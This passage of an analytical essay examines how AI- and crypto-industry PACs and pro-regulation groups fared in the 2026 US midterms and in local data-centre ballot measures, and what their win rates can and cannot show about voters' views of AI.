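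The network's candidates lost the three competitive races that Gage counts: Buckhout's, Aaron Flint's in Montana, and that of Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. The network spent more on Graham than on any other candidate in the general election, with estimates ranging from $3.2 million to $4.8 million. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline", so the industry's support may have helped Andrews attack her.

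A high win rate would not have proved much either. Fairshake's spokesman told a newsletter that its candidates had won 86 of 93 races, about 92 percent. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. If it had picked sides in those 18 by coin toss, it could have expected to win nine, and its overall win rate would still have been about 90 percent.

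Supporting likely winners can still make sense, because a new member in a safe seat may stay in Congress for decades and remember who helped. In that case the spending buys goodwill rather than victories, and its success will depend on how those members vote on AI.

### The groups on the other side

Public First backed candidates from both parties. Its winning Democrats included Manny Rutinel in Colorado, Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania and Scott Wiener, the author of California's vetoed SB 1047. Four of its Republicans lost, two in Texas, one in Alabama and one in Florida. Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator from Nebraska whom it supported in his primary, was an exception. If voters had mainly been rewarding support for AI safeguards, Public First's Republicans should have done better.

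The two big networks backed opposing candidates in one Florida district. The Democrat Jared Moskowitz, backed by the industry's Leading the Future, beat the Republican Scott Singer, backed by Public First. Candidates favoured by the industry's opponents won elsewhere, and in most cases the winner was the Democrat.

Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together had perfect records because all 11 of their targets lost. That total counts Jon Husted, the Republican senator from Ohio, twice because both groups opposed him. Nine of the ten people targeted were Republicans, in a very good year for Democrats. The tenth, Jimmy Gomez, was a Democrat from Los Angeles, so a swing towards Democrats can't explain his defeat, but he had nearly lost the seat in 2022.

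Some of this spending also came very late. On 23 October, 11 days before the vote, Gold (2026) reported in *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* that Tomorrow Together had taken its campaign into the Ohio and Kansas Senate races with $2.5 million of advertisements. In Ohio, Husted lost to Sherrod Brown even though the crypto industry had spent more than $64 million on Husted's side, so it is hard to credit Tomorrow Together's much smaller sum with his defeat.

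### Is Alliance for a Better Future on the industry's side?

Alliance for a Better Future wants tougher AI rules. Gage is wrong to call it "pro-AI" and an ally of Leading the Future, and to count its defeats among the Tech Right's. The alliance started in March 2026 with members that included the Heritage Foundation, the Institute for Family Studies and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026) quotes the alliance's chief executive, Janet Kelly, accusing technology companies of seeking "regulatory and legal amnesty" and the removal of state protections. The Institute for Family Studies presented the alliance as a response to lobbying by Big Tech and Andreessen Horowitz.

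Brad Littlejohn, one of its leaders, traces its origins to the summer of 2025, when Congress was debating the ban on state AI laws. In *Fighting for a Better Future*, he describes a group of conservatives who came together in an online chat to fight this "outrageous proposal".

The alliance calls itself both "pro-innovation" and pro-family, so the confusion is understandable. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that it paid for a Kansas advertisement that promoted AI and warned that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would regulate it "for their benefit". But its candidates were better described as socially conservative than as pro-innovation. It spent about $1 million on Rogers, who wanted to slow AI down, and $810,000 on Collins, who wanted balance. Both lost, which is better evidence that Republicans did badly than that voters punished support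 for fast AI.

### Data centres on the ballot

Voters in ten states had a more direct say through 41 local ballot measures about data centres. The industry lost all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota. Almost 20 of the measures were in Ohio. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter, and Perry, Ohio, put conditions on large operators that want tax breaks, according to the Semafor report quoted in Merchant (2026), *A generative election*.

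These votes are stronger evidence of opposition than the congressional races, because people were voting on a policy with no party label. Ohio voted for Trump three times, so many Republicans there probably voted against the industry.

The votes are much weaker evidence about AI itself because, as with the populists' complaints, a resident may object only to the noise or the electricity bills. The places that voted were also not typical, since local measures usually reach the ballot where opponents have already organised, often against a particular project. The 40 defeats out of 41 therefore don't show how American towns in general would vote on a data centre.

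### A wave election and hand-picked races

Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, says that anger over data centres helped the Democrats win. That is plausible, and Democrats evidently thought the subject was useful, because candidates in more than 130 federal and governors' races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres. But Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, including many in places where no AI group spent anything. A president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and voters in 2026 were also angry about prices, corruption and the war with Iran.

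An exit poll found that 56 percent of voters considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, though Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, point out that more people said the same about other issues. This result is compatible with Shor's ranking of AI in 22nd place, because a voter can call ten issues "major" when asked about each one separately and still put AI near the bottom when asked which matter most. The exit poll also doesn't show whether voters who considered AI important wanted stricter rules, cheaper electricity or faster progress.

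The groups' choice of races makes their records harder to interpret. Leading the Future avoided most close races, so its few defeats are a small sample. Tomorrow Together targeted six vulnerable Republicans, the ones most likely to lose anyway, so it might have had the same record if it had spent nothing.

A better test would compare similar districts. Suppose Republican candidates lost six points on average compared with 2024, but lost nine in districts where AI groups attacked them. The extra three points would be a first estimate of the attacks' effect. That estimate could be too high if the groups had picked candidates who were already losing support. An experiment that showed the advertisements only in randomly chosen areas would avoid this problem.
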